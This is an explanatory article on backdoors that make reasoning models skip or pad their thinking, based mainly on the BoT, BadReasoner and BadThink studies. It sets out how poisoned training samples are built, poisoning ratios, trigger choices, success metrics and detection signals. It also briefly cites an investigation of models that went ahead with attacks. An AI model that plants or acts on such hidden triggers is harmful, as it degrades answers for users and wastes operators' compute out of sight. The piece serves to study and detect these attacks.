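# Backdoors that shorten or lengthen the reasoning of AI models

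## Reasoning models, thinking tokens and how a backdoor is planted

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it gives its final answer. A backdoor is a behavior that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, a length backdoor makes a reasoning model either answer without thinking or think far longer than the question needs. In the best-known examples, *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made models stop thinking, while *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) and *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) made them think longer and were designed to keep the answer correct.

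### Tokens and the thinking block

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or a piece of one. It writes one token at a time. From the input and the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The serving software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on text that is now one token longer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *To Think or Not to Think*, a later version of the BoT paper, write the probability of a whole output $y$ as a product over its tokens:

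$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is all the output before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each extra token requires another run of the model, and every token in the text, including thinking tokens, affects the ones after it.

A reasoning model uses this same procedure for its thinking. It writes a special token that opens a thinking block, then the reasoning trace, then another special token that closes the block, and then the answer. These special tokens are called thought delimiters. Developers rely on them to hide the trace in an application or to score the reasoning and the answer separately during training. Normally, the block ends when the model writes the closing token, unless the text first reaches the generation cap, the largest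 number of tokens the service allows for one request.

Reasoning models differ from earlier chat models mainly in their training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports no obvious difference in structure between the two, apart from some designs that reason without writing the steps down. Developers start from a well-trained chat model and teach it to write long traces by having it imitate worked examples, by reinforcement learning (which rewards attempts that turn out well), or by both. How long a model thinks is therefore learned, and further training can change it.

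Reasoning before answering takes more tokens and time. Zhu and colleagues compared Marco-o1, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, with the chat model it was built on, using the 500 math problems in MATH-500. Marco-o1 improved accuracy by 17%, but it wrote 2.66 times as many tokens and took 4.08 times as long. The two models also differ in what they learned during fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the value of thinking. Still, more thinking tokens tend to help on hard math and coding tasks.

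Longer reasoning improves accuracy only up to a point. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) collects studies in which accuracy rises with the length of the trace, peaks, and then falls. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that shorter traces often lead to the more accurate answer, and that correct solutions backtrack less often than wrong ones. Some of this may be because hard questions produce both long traces and mistakes. An attacker who removes the thinking from a hard problem will therefore probably make the answer worse, while one who pads it will mostly waste computing time.

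### What a poisoned sample looks like

A training set for a reasoning model is a list of examples, each with a question $x$, a reasoning trace $r$ and an answer $y$. A clean sample is such an example in its original form. To make a poisoned sample, the attacker adds the trigger to the question and swaps the trace for a different one, $r'$, but leaves the answer alone:

$$(x,\; r,\; y) \;\longrightarrow\; (x \oplus \text{trigger},\; r',\; y)$$

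The notation comes from Liu and colleagues, and $\oplus$ means joining two pieces of text. In their backdoor, $r'$ is a padded trace. If $r'$ is empty, the same formula describes a backdoor that removes the thinking. The examples below are invented and use a placeholder in place of the trigger.

| Sample | Input | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | What do 14 pens cost at 3 euros each? | Thinking block: 10 × 3 = 30, 4 × 3 = 12, 30 + 12 = 42. Answer: 42 euros. |
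| Poisoned, to shorten | The same question, plus the trigger | Thinking block: empty. Answer: 42 euros. |
| Poisoned, to lengthen | The same question, plus the trigger | Thinking block: the same sums, then several needless re-checks. Answer: 42 euros. |

The attacker needs the clean samples as much as the poisoned ones, because they teach the model when to leave its thinking alone. Trained on poisoned samples only, a model might shorten or pad its thinking for everybody, and its owner would notice at the first test. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, put the general recipe as a single minimization over both kinds of data:

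$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,\,y)\, \in\, D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)$$

In this formula, $y$ is the whole target output, $f_\theta$ is the model, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model's output is far from the target. The attack works if, with the resulting weights $\theta^*$, the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs and shows the planted behavior on triggered ones.

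All three answers in the table are right, which makes the poisoned samples harder to detect. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Thought-Transfer* that earlier high-success attacks on reasoning models combine a trigger with flawed reasoning and an incorrect answer, which makes them comparatively easy to catch. Length backdoors differ from these attacks, and a poisoned sample that shortens the reasoning will pass a check against the answer key. The trained model gives wrong answers later, when it skips reasoning that a hard problem requires.

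### Getting the samples into the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further on inputs paired with target outputs. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives each token of the target output a higher probability. The rows of the table above are the only data required.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, one better and one worse, and adjusts its weights to make the better output more likely relative to the worse one. Zhu and colleagues label the output with thinking as better and the bare answer as worse when the question is clean, and swap the labels when it contains the trigger.

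Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does either kind of training with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and, for each large weight matrix $W$ that it adapts, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. The result is a small file that users can load on top of the original model or merge into it.

### Two ways in

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers by what they control. An attacker who controls some of the training data can carry out data poisoning, and one who controls the model's parameters can carry out model poisoning.

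A data poisoner secretly adds samples to a dataset that someone else will train on. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who can modify part of the fine-tuning data but not the architecture, the training procedure or the machines that later run the model. Such an attacker could plant samples in public collections of reasoning traces. Chaudhari and colleagues list six popular ones on the sharing site Hugging Face, the most downloaded being OpenThoughts-114k, with 76,000 downloads a month. A single trace in these collections often runs to thousands of tokens, so checking them by hand takes a lot of work. The attack is harder because the victim chooses the training settings and how much clean data to mix with the poison.

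In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. When they fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned samples again mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoors in the study made models write gibberish, switch language or comply with harmful requests, so backdoors that change reasoning length may need a different number of samples.

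Poisoning rates from one stage of training are also hard to apply to another. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, used a poisoning rate of 25% in fine-tuning, or roughly 600 poisoned records of an agent at work. It contrasts this with a rate of 0.1% in a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 million poisoned tokens.

An attacker can also train or edit a model and publish its weights. Yi and colleagues describe this attacker as having full control while making the model but none over the victim's servers afterwards. The attacker can choose the training method and how much of the training data to poison, test the result and try again, but then has to get a developer to download the model and build a service on it. The developer may well train the model further. According to NIST, researchers have found backdoors that survive such fine-tuning.

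The same backdoor can suit an attacker in either position. In the first version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who fine-tunes the model; in the later version, they assume one who injects data into the victim's training set. Half of the training set in the earlier experiments was poisoned, which is easy to arrange for an attacker who assembles the whole set but usually impossible for one who contributes to someone else's.

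Someone must then send the trigger. Wen and colleagues distinguish users who collude with the attacker and send it on purpose from innocent users who send it unknowingly. If the backdoor lengthens reasoning, the attacker can simply be a customer. In the scenario of Yi and colleagues, the attacker sends triggered queries to the victim's service until it runs short of capacity. A backdoor that shortens reasoning is less useful to attackers who send the trigger themselves, since they only get a worse answer. It does its harm when the trigger appears in other people's questions, which is a reason to choose an ordinary phrase. Zhu and colleagues tested one, as well as random strings of tokens that a user might notice.

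### What the experiments measure

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears. Each paper has its own criterion for whether the behavior appeared.

| Work | Planted behavior | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Skipped thinking | No tokens between the thought delimiters |
| Liu and colleagues | Longer thinking | A trace more than twice as long as the median normal trace |
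| Yi and colleagues | Longer thinking | No success rate; average tokens and accuracy instead |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rises by more than 50 |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch from English to German | The output changes language |

Two attacks can therefore both have success rates near 100% and produce quite different results. When Zhu and colleagues used DPO on the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, they counted 99.8% success, but the triggered outputs averaged 641 tokens, against 1,831 without the trigger. With the thinking block empty, the model may have done some of its reasoning in the answer. The threshold of twice the median has a different weakness, which is that a trace 2.1 times the normal length counts the same as one 17 times the normal length. Lengths also vary from run to run, so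 even a model with no backdoor will sometimes exceed the threshold by chance.

The inflation ratio, which is the average length of the triggered traces divided by the average length of the normal ones, better measures the size of the effect. Zhu and colleagues report the relative change in tokens instead, and a change of −90% corresponds to a ratio of 0.1. Neither figure shows how long the normal traces are. A trace that grows from 50 tokens to 200 and one that grows from 2,000 to 8,000 both have a ratio of four, but the second adds 40 times as many tokens to the bill.

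Accuracy without the trigger shows whether the backdoor stays hidden in ordinary use, and accuracy with the trigger shows how the backdoor affects the answers. Zhu and colleagues, however, use "clean accuracy" to mean the share of ordinary inputs on which the model still shows its reasoning, whether or not the answer is right. Some papers state a loss of accuracy in percentage points and others relative to the starting value, so a fall from 80% to 60% can be reported as either 20 points or 25%.

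Souly and colleagues add near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when an input contains a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger. It would be useful for length backdoors whose triggers resemble ordinary requests, because it indicates how often they would activate by accident. Neither BoT's first version nor BadThink includes it among its main measures.

### Length backdoors among other reasoning backdoors

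Length can also be the trigger instead of the effect. In the attack that Wen and colleagues published in May 2026, the model misbehaves once the input reaches a certain number of tokens. The misbehavior can be unrelated to length, such as revealing the developer's hidden instructions.

Many other reasoning backdoors change the content of the model's reasoning. *Critical-CoT* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the trigger causes the model to insert a malicious step into its trace, leading to a wrong answer. The attacker plants the backdoor by fine-tuning the model or by placing doctored worked examples in the prompt. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026), repeated exposure to harmless-looking triggers gradually moves a model from correct reasoning to weak and then incorrect reasoning. Chaudhari and colleagues put no trigger in their data. They altered the traces of training examples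 on one subject, such as organic chemistry, and the trained models then gave biased recommendations on another, such as online privacy, with success rates above 70%.

A length backdoor can change how much a model reasons without changing the content of the steps. A reviewer who looks for false steps may find none, because every step in a padded trace may be correct and an empty trace has no steps to check.

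Surveys classify length backdoors differently. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) sorts attacks by how they manipulate the reasoning. It classes BoT as "associative" because the attack ties the trigger directly to a behavior and bypasses the reasoning. It classes BadReasoner as "passive", along with attacks that inject flawed logic, because the model follows an implanted rule to write more. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) sorts attacks by the model's output. It places BadReasoner and BadThink under overthinking, where the text stays on the task and stops normally, and separates this from "unbounded drift", where the text loops or fails to stop. The second scheme is more useful for studying resource use, but it has no category for BoT, which saves tokens. The first scheme separates BoT from BadReasoner more sharply than their construction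 warrants, since in supervised fine-tuning both come from the same kind of poisoned sample, with the reasoning trace emptied for BoT and padded for BadReasoner.

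## Poisons that make a model skip its thinking

Zhu and colleagues released BoT in February 2025 as the first backdoor aimed at a reasoning model's thinking, and published a much-revised version later that year. The name first stood for "Break CoT" (CoT is chain of thought) and later for "Breaking of Thought". In both versions, the trigger makes the model leave its thinking block empty almost every time. On MATH-500 problems, the triggered 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost about 73% of its accuracy in the first version of the paper but about 28% in the revised one. Most of that difference probably comes from what the models wrote after the empty block.

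### How BoT ties the trigger to an empty block

For the fine-tuning attack, Zhu and colleagues started from OpenO1-SFT, a public collection of questions with reasoning traces and answers. They picked 200 examples at random, added the trigger to the end of each question and deleted the reasoning trace. They left another 200 examples unchanged, so half of the training set was poisoned (a poisoning ratio of 0.5).

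The attacker wants new weights $\theta'$ that make the model behave like this:

$$\text{output}_{\theta'} = \begin{cases} \langle r \rangle\, y & \text{if the input is } x \\ \langle\;\rangle\, y & \text{if the input is } x \oplus \tau \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\tau$ is the trigger and $y$ is the answer. The angle brackets stand for the thought delimiters, so $\langle r \rangle$ is a thinking block that holds the trace $r$, and $\langle\;\rangle$ is an empty one. Fine-tuning moves the weights towards this behavior by minimizing

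$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{D_{\text{clean}}} \log \pi_\theta\big(\langle r \rangle\, y \mid x\big) \;-\; \sum_{D_{\text{poison}}} \log \pi_\theta\big(\langle\;\rangle\, y \mid x \oplus \tau\big)$$

The first sum covers the clean samples and the second covers the poisoned ones. The second sum trains the model to reproduce both the empty block and the answers in the poisoned samples, which can range from a bare number to a full written solution.

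The DPO variant uses pairs of outputs, $y^+$ and $y^-$, and trains the model to favor $y^+$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\sum \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

In this formula, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$, which Zhu and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much a given shift away from $\pi_0$ changes the loss. The output with the trace is $y^+$ for a clean question and $y^-$ for one with the trigger. Both outputs in a pair contain the same answer, so the better one differs from the worse one only in whether the trace is there.

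These attacks take little computing power. In the revised paper, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 in nine minutes on one consumer graphics card, while DPO took 46 minutes on two workstation cards. Further training on 50 clean examples barely weakened the backdoor.

A week after releasing DeepSeek-R1, its developers changed the model's input template so that it always opens the thinking block. Zhu and colleagues adapted their poisoned samples by dropping the opening delimiter, so the model starts by writing the closing one, which ends the block immediately. On the smallest DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the adapted attack still succeeded on 99.4% of triggered inputs.

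### What the first version found

The first experiments covered three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 and two other open reasoning models, Marco-o1 and QwQ. The trigger was a short, ordinary question that a user might well add to a request.

| Model | Success, SFT / DPO | Tokens without → with trigger (SFT) | MATH-500 accuracy without → with trigger (SFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 97.7% / 100% | 1,487 → 18 | 93.0% → 25.0% |
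| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 94.6% / 99.8% | 2,179 → 273 | 91.8% → 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 92.9% / 96.9% | 1,900 → 70 | 93.2% → 30.6% |
| Marco-o1 (7B) | 97.4% / 100% | 904 → 9 | 89.0% → 23.8% |
| QwQ (32B) | 94.7% / 97.6% | 1,212 → 10 | 87.0% → 35.8% |

Zhu and colleagues measured success and length on 1,000 randomly selected questions but accuracy on standard benchmarks, so the 18 tokens and the 25.0% in the top row come from different sets of answers. DeepSeek-R1-7B also lost much of its accuracy on other benchmarks, falling from 53.3% to 16.7% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, and from 32.1% to 12.5% on 64 programming problems.

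In one of the printed examples, the problem is to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and a parabola. Without the trigger, QwQ wrote down the squared distance, differentiated it, compared the critical points and got the correct answer, 17. With the trigger, QwQ answered 36, Marco-o1 answered 10 and DeepSeek-R1-7B answered 13, all with no working.

On ordinary inputs the models mostly behaved normally. They still showed their reasoning at least 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 93.0% on MATH-500, against 92.8% before the attack. In *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models*, a talk by the paper's senior author, Wu (2025) described the harm to normal performance as very slight. QwQ was an exception, as the fine-tuning attack lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 without the trigger from 50.0% to 33.3% and shortened its normal outputs from 1,919 tokens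 to 1,212. DeepSeek-R1-7B's normal outputs also shrank by about a quarter, while the other three models' outputs grew slightly. The poison may have affected ordinary behavior, or the clean half of the training set may have contained shorter traces than these two models usually write.

### Poisoning ratio, trigger and model size

Zhu and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio on Marco-o1 from 0.1 to 0.9. The trigger often failed at low ratios, though the model kept thinking on ordinary questions, while at high ratios the trigger worked but the model also started to skip its thinking on ordinary questions. A ratio of about 0.5 gave the best compromise. In the revised experiments, on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the success rate dropped below 80% when the ratio was under 0.2, and they settled on 0.4.

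In the talk, Wu called the altered share of the training data very small. That describes the number of samples (a few hundred) much better than their share (40% or 50%). The published tests do not show how BoT would work with 200 poisoned samples among 100,000 clean ones.

An attack needs more poisoned samples if its trigger is an ordinary phrase rather than random tokens. At a poisoning ratio of 0.5, the difference was negligible on DeepSeek-R1-7B, where random tokens succeeded on 98.0% of inputs and the ordinary phrase on 97.7%. But at a ratio of 0.1, which is 40 poisoned samples in a training set of 400, random tokens still reached 100% on both the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. Zhu and colleagues think random tokens are easier to learn because they look so unlike normal text. The trigger's length and position mattered less, though longer random triggers generally worked better,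 and a trigger at the end of the question did slightly better than one at the start.

The first paper also suggests that larger models resist the attack better, because the attack's success rate under fine-tuning fell from 97.7% on the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 92.9% on the 32-billion-parameter version. The revised results do not support this, since the rates on MATH-500 were between 99.8% and 100% for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, and the lowest rate, 97.6%, was for the smallest model.

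### Why the two versions disagree about the damage

The revised paper covers eight models and uses a training set of 400 examples with a poisoning ratio of 0.4. If the 400 are the whole set, 160 of them were poisoned, slightly fewer than in the first version. With the trigger, DeepSeek-R1-7B lost 27.5% of its accuracy on MATH-500 and 70.6% on AIME 2024. These are relative losses, whereas the first version gives percentage points. The drop it reports, from 93.0% to 25.0%, is 68 points, or 73% in relative terms, so the two versions' results still differ when expressed in the same units.

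The revised paper gives length and accuracy under the trigger as percentage changes from the unmodified model, and lists that model's values in its appendix. Without modification, DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 93.0% of MATH-500 problems and normally wrote 3,298 tokens for each. Under the trigger, its output was 88.2% shorter, at about 390 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 27.5%, to about 67%. A model can write out a short solution in 390 tokens but not in 18.

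The answers probably got longer because the training data changed. For the revised experiments, Zhu and colleagues switched most models to R1-Distill-SFT, a dataset of outputs from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Models in this family often solve the problem in the thinking block and then repeat the solution in numbered steps in the answer. In the first version's appendix, normal outputs from models tuned on OpenO1-SFT mostly end with just the result, such as "17". If the two datasets follow these patterns, deleting the reasoning trace removes all the steps from an OpenO1-SFT example but leaves those in the answer of an R1-Distill-SFT example, so a model trained on the latter would still learn to write them out.

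Marco-o1 provides a useful check, because it was the one model for which Zhu and colleagues kept the old dataset.

| Model and version | Training data | Tokens with trigger | MATH-500 accuracy without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, first | OpenO1-SFT | 18 | 93.0% → 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, revised | R1-Distill-SFT | about 390 | 93.0% → about 67% |
| Marco-o1, first | OpenO1-SFT | 9 | 89.0% → 23.8% |
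| Marco-o1, revised | OpenO1-SFT | about 28 | 72.0% → about 17% |

In the revised rows, the accuracy without the trigger is the unmodified model's, and the token counts are for MATH-500. Marco-o1 collapsed in both versions. Other settings also changed, including the poisoning ratio, batch size, LoRA rank and evaluation software, but they changed for Marco-o1 too and did not weaken the attack on it. Running Marco-o1 on the new dataset would complete the comparison.

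Two other results fit this explanation. In the first version, DeepSeek-R1-14B averaged 273 tokens under the trigger, much more than the other models, and kept 58.6% accuracy, a figure that is similar in the revised paper, at about 63%. In the revised paper, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 gave visible answers of about 170 tokens after DPO, compared with about 390 after fine-tuning, and its relative loss on MATH-500 was 52% after DPO, compared with 27% after fine-tuning.

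The length of the visible answer does not fully explain accuracy. In the first version, the same 32-billion-parameter model averaged 415 tokens after DPO and still scored only 37.8% on MATH-500. However, the lengths in that version were measured on the separate 1,000 questions, some of which may have called for longer answers than a math problem does. The revised appendix also prints two triggered outputs from the fine-tuning attack, and neither contains a worked solution. One restates the rule of a number sequence and then gives 27 as its first term above 125. The other is just three numbers. These two wrong answers were picked to illustrate the attack, so they are weak evidence about thousands of outputs, and an accuracy of 67% would be very hard to reach with answers like these.

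Another problem with the revised figures is that they compare the backdoored model's triggered output with the original model's output, so any general harm from the fine-tuning is counted as harm from skipped thinking. The first version uses a better test, comparing the same backdoored model with and without the trigger. However, the first version gives the unmodified Marco-o1 an accuracy of 93.2% on MATH-500, while the revised paper gives 72.0% for what should be the same model.

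### An empty thinking block can leave the reasoning in the answer

BoT's success rate depends only on the thinking block, so a DeepSeek-R1-7B model that wrote 18 tokens and one that wrote 390 both count as complete successes. The first wrote almost no reasoning, while the second probably did some of its reasoning in the output that the user sees.

Models with no backdoor also keep reasoning in their answers when thinking is turned off. A hybrid model lets the user turn thinking on or off with a control token in the prompt. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, an open hybrid model, on the 2024 AIME problems. With thinking on, it scored 63% and wrote 11,394 tokens on average. With thinking off, it scored 24% and still wrote 4,062 tokens, far more than it takes to state an answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that hybrid models in no-thinking mode write longer answers than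 an ordinary chat model and still use words typical of self-checking. It describes this mode as a softened form of thinking.

Zhu and colleagues also built a tool that uses an outside model to monitor the reasoning and close the thinking block once there is enough of it. With this tool, DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 1,267 tokens inside the block and 4,031 after it on AIME 2024. Its accuracy rose by about 12% in relative terms, although it wrote less than half as much as usual in total. Under the BoT trigger, the same model wrote about 1,000 tokens on these problems and lost 71% of its accuracy. Moving the reasoning out of the thinking block may do little harm as long as the model still writes enough of it.

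A model does some computation even when it gives an answer without any written steps, because it runs in full for every token it writes. DeepSeek-R1-7B got a quarter of the MATH-500 problems right while writing almost nothing. To know what a skip-thinking backdoor has removed, a tester therefore needs to measure the length of the whole output and check whether the visible answer contains any steps.

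### How the loss grows with difficulty

In the first version, Zhu and colleagues sorted math problems into four levels of difficulty and compared DeepSeek-R1-7B with and without the trigger. The relative loss in accuracy was 3.2% on basic problems and 82.7% on expert ones. In the revised version, losses also rose with difficulty. The seven models trained on R1-Distill-SFT lost between 22% and 34% of their accuracy on MATH-500 and between 71% and 90% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 with the trigger was 16.7% in both versions. A short visible solution was enough for many MATH-500 problems but did not help with the AIME problems.

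One result seems to contradict this pattern. On the English version of MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school word problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 15.2%, a relative loss of 84%, which is as bad as at the expert level. Grade-school problems are easy for an adult, but they usually take several steps of arithmetic, and a model that writes only the result has to do them all at once. The number of steps that depend on each other probably predicts the loss better than the age at which people learn the material.

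The basic level must then contain problems simpler than those in MGSM, and it must be small. With the trigger, the model solved 25.0% of MATH-500 and 15.2% of MGSM, so the problems on which it kept nearly all of its accuracy can make up at most a quarter of either benchmark.

This matters for testing because an ordinary phrase can turn up in a test question by accident. If the question needs only one step, the answer will probably be right, and a tester who checks only the answers will miss the backdoor. Problems with several steps are more likely to reveal it, but a test can also be too hard. Marco-o1 solved five AIME 2024 problems (16.7%) without the trigger and three (10.0%) with it, a drop that a tester could easily attribute to chance. The best test problems are those the model solves reliably when it thinks and rarely when it does not.

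Output length is a more sensitive sign of this poisoning than accuracy. If a model normally writes hundreds of tokens about an easy question and then writes only ten, its behavior has changed, even if both answers are correct.

### What else is lost with the trace

Hu and colleagues point out that defenses don't work against BoT if they search the trace for inconsistent or harmful steps. Users also lose a way to check the answer. When QwQ answered 36 to the parabola problem, nothing in the output showed where it had gone wrong, or that it had not worked through the problem.

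Investigators also use traces to find out why a model did something harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) followed a July 2026 security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It examined how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and several others reasoned when they carried out attacks. The share of runs in which a model went ahead with an attack and at some point wrote about possible harm to real people or systems ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. The investigators also drew up 15 types of clearly invalid justification and counted how often each appeared. If the thinking blocks had been empty, they would still have had a record of what the models did, but much less evidence about whether a model had considered the harm before carrying on. Full traces do not settle that question either, since a model may consider something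 without writing it down.

Skipping the reasoning may also make a model easier to mislead. *Too Fast to Doubt* (2026) studied models built for quick decisions, such as Jev, which returns a choice or a score instead of free text. False evidence planted in the input misled these models more easily than models that reasoned first, and instructions to be cautious sometimes made the attack stronger. About 30 tokens of reasoning restored their robustness but slowed the decision. These models skip reasoning by design, and the BoT experiments used only math and programming problems, so the result may not carry over to backdoored models. If it does, a model that gives only an answer under the trigger would be easier to mislead than one that still writes a few lines of reasoning.

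### Replications and later attacks

No one appears to have independently replicated BoT. Chaudhari and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both describe it as earlier work, but the measurements come from the group that designed it and cover only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. To attack a closed model, someone would need to know its thought delimiters and have a way to fine-tune it. When BoT's first version appeared, no company offered fine-tuning for a closed reasoning model.

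Newer reasoning backdoors mostly keep the reasoning trace and change its contents. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* lists several, including ShadowCoT, which takes over selected reasoning steps, and DarkMind, which reacts to triggers in the model's own reasoning instead of in the question. Another, MirageBackdoor, leaves a harmless-looking trace and steers the model to a wrong final answer. Attackers have good reason to keep the trace, since a simple script can flag every empty thinking block but would never catch MirageBackdoor. The script is less useful on a hybrid model, which may leave the block empty whenever a user turns thinking off.

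## Poisons that lengthen the thinking and aim to keep the answer correct

A script that looks for empty thinking blocks won't catch an attack that pads the reasoning trace, and users have little reason to complain if the answer stays correct. BadReasoner (Yi et al., July 2025) and BadThink (Liu et al., AAAI proceedings, March 2026) are both designed to lengthen the reasoning while keeping the answer correct. Both attacks made outputs longer, but BadReasoner's "overthinking" models still wrote less than an unmodified model normally does, and BadThink's smaller models often no longer gave the correct answer.

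### BadReasoner turns repeated triggers into extra checks

Most backdoors are either on or off. Yi and colleagues wanted one that an attacker could turn up or down, so they used a short keyword as the trigger and let the number of repetitions set the strength $S$:

$$q^* = q \oplus \underbrace{t \oplus \cdots \oplus t}_{S \text{ times}}$$

Here $q$ is the question and $t$ is the keyword. Each poisoned sample pairs such a question with a trace that contains exactly $S$ redundant "refinement steps". Another language model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote these traces. It received the problem, a correct solution and $S$, with instructions to keep the solution, add $S$ passages that re-check the result or try another approach, and end on the correct answer.

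Yi and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune five open reasoning models on 100 clean samples, 100 poisoned samples with one repetition and 100 with two. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on the 300 original samples, without triggers or padding.

In one example, the question is how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle if one places 4 pieces a minute and the other half as many. Without the trigger, the backdoored 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 wrote 117 tokens. With one repetition of the trigger, it also verified the combined rate and wrote 289 tokens. With two, it double-checked the calculation, then tried an alternative approach, and wrote 368 tokens. It gave the correct answer, one hour, in all three cases.

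The table gives averages for the backdoored models at strengths 0, 1 and 2, measured on 100 randomly selected test questions. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

| Model | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 135 / 315 / 458 | 66 / 76 / 80% | 254 / 704 / 859 | 45 / 61 / 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 142 / 315 / 421 | 81 / 80 / 81% | 236 / 778 / 898 | 42 / 72 / 66% |
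| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 136 / 322 / 417 | 86 / 82 / 85% | 243 / 680 / 871 | 46 / 69 / 76% |
| Marco-o1 (7B) | 171 / 330 / 427 | 74 / 75 / 76% | 261 / 756 / 892 | 32 / 64 / 61% |
| QwQ (32B) | 162 / 313 / 424 | 87 / 87 / 88% | 269 / 759 / 891 | 49 / 78 / 78% |

For DeepSeek-R1-7B on GSM8K, the inflation ratio is 2.3 with one repetition and 3.4 with two. The copy trained only on clean samples produced 150, 129 and 130 tokens for the same three kinds of input, so the keyword lengthens the output only if the model has been trained to respond to it.

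### How finely the trigger controls the length

In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the first repetition added more tokens than the second, although Yi and colleagues describe the increase in length as proportional to the strength of the trigger. The gap is widest on MATH-500, where the first repetition added between 437 and 542 tokens and the second between 120 and 191. The first repetition may have added more because DeepSeek-Chat wrote a longer refinement step when it had to write only one. It is also possible that the first repetition switches the model from a terse style to a fuller one, and that the second only adds another check.

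Yi and colleagues tested how much poison the attack needs by keeping the 100 clean samples and varying the number of poisoned ones. They conclude that 20 samples are enough to plant the backdoor in DeepSeek-R1-7B. This means 20 for each of the two strengths, so 40 of the 140 training samples (29%) were poisoned. They used a modest criterion for success, which was that the average output be longer with two repetitions than with one. The attack met it at 20 samples, and the gap tended to widen as they added more.

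Yi and colleagues trained on 400 samples covering zero to three repetitions, then tested whether the pattern extended to four. Outputs grew longer again in all five models, while accuracy leveled off. This suggests that the models had learned a relationship between repetitions and length, rather than just memorizing separate responses. But four is only one step beyond the training range, and these tests don't show whether 20 or 50 repetitions would produce the thousands of tokens per request that an attacker would need to overload a service.

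The trigger's wording and position mattered little. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, a short ordinary question worked as well as the keyword, and a trigger at the start of the prompt worked as well as one at the end. In each case, the reasoning grew longer as the number of repetitions rose.

### BadReasoner's normal traces were already short

An inflation ratio depends on the length of the normal trace, and 135 tokens is very short for DeepSeek-R1-7B. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduces a backdoor that keeps models from finishing, reports that the unmodified model averages 525 tokens on GSM8K. Papers on making reasoning more efficient have also measured this model, including *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) adds figures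 for MATH-500.

| Source | State of DeepSeek-R1-7B | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Fine-tuned on clean samples only | 150 tokens, 64% | 272 tokens, 38% |
| Yi and colleagues | Backdoored, no trigger | 135 tokens, 66% | 254 tokens, 45% |
| Yi and colleagues | Backdoored, two repetitions | 458 tokens, 80% | 859 tokens, 64% |
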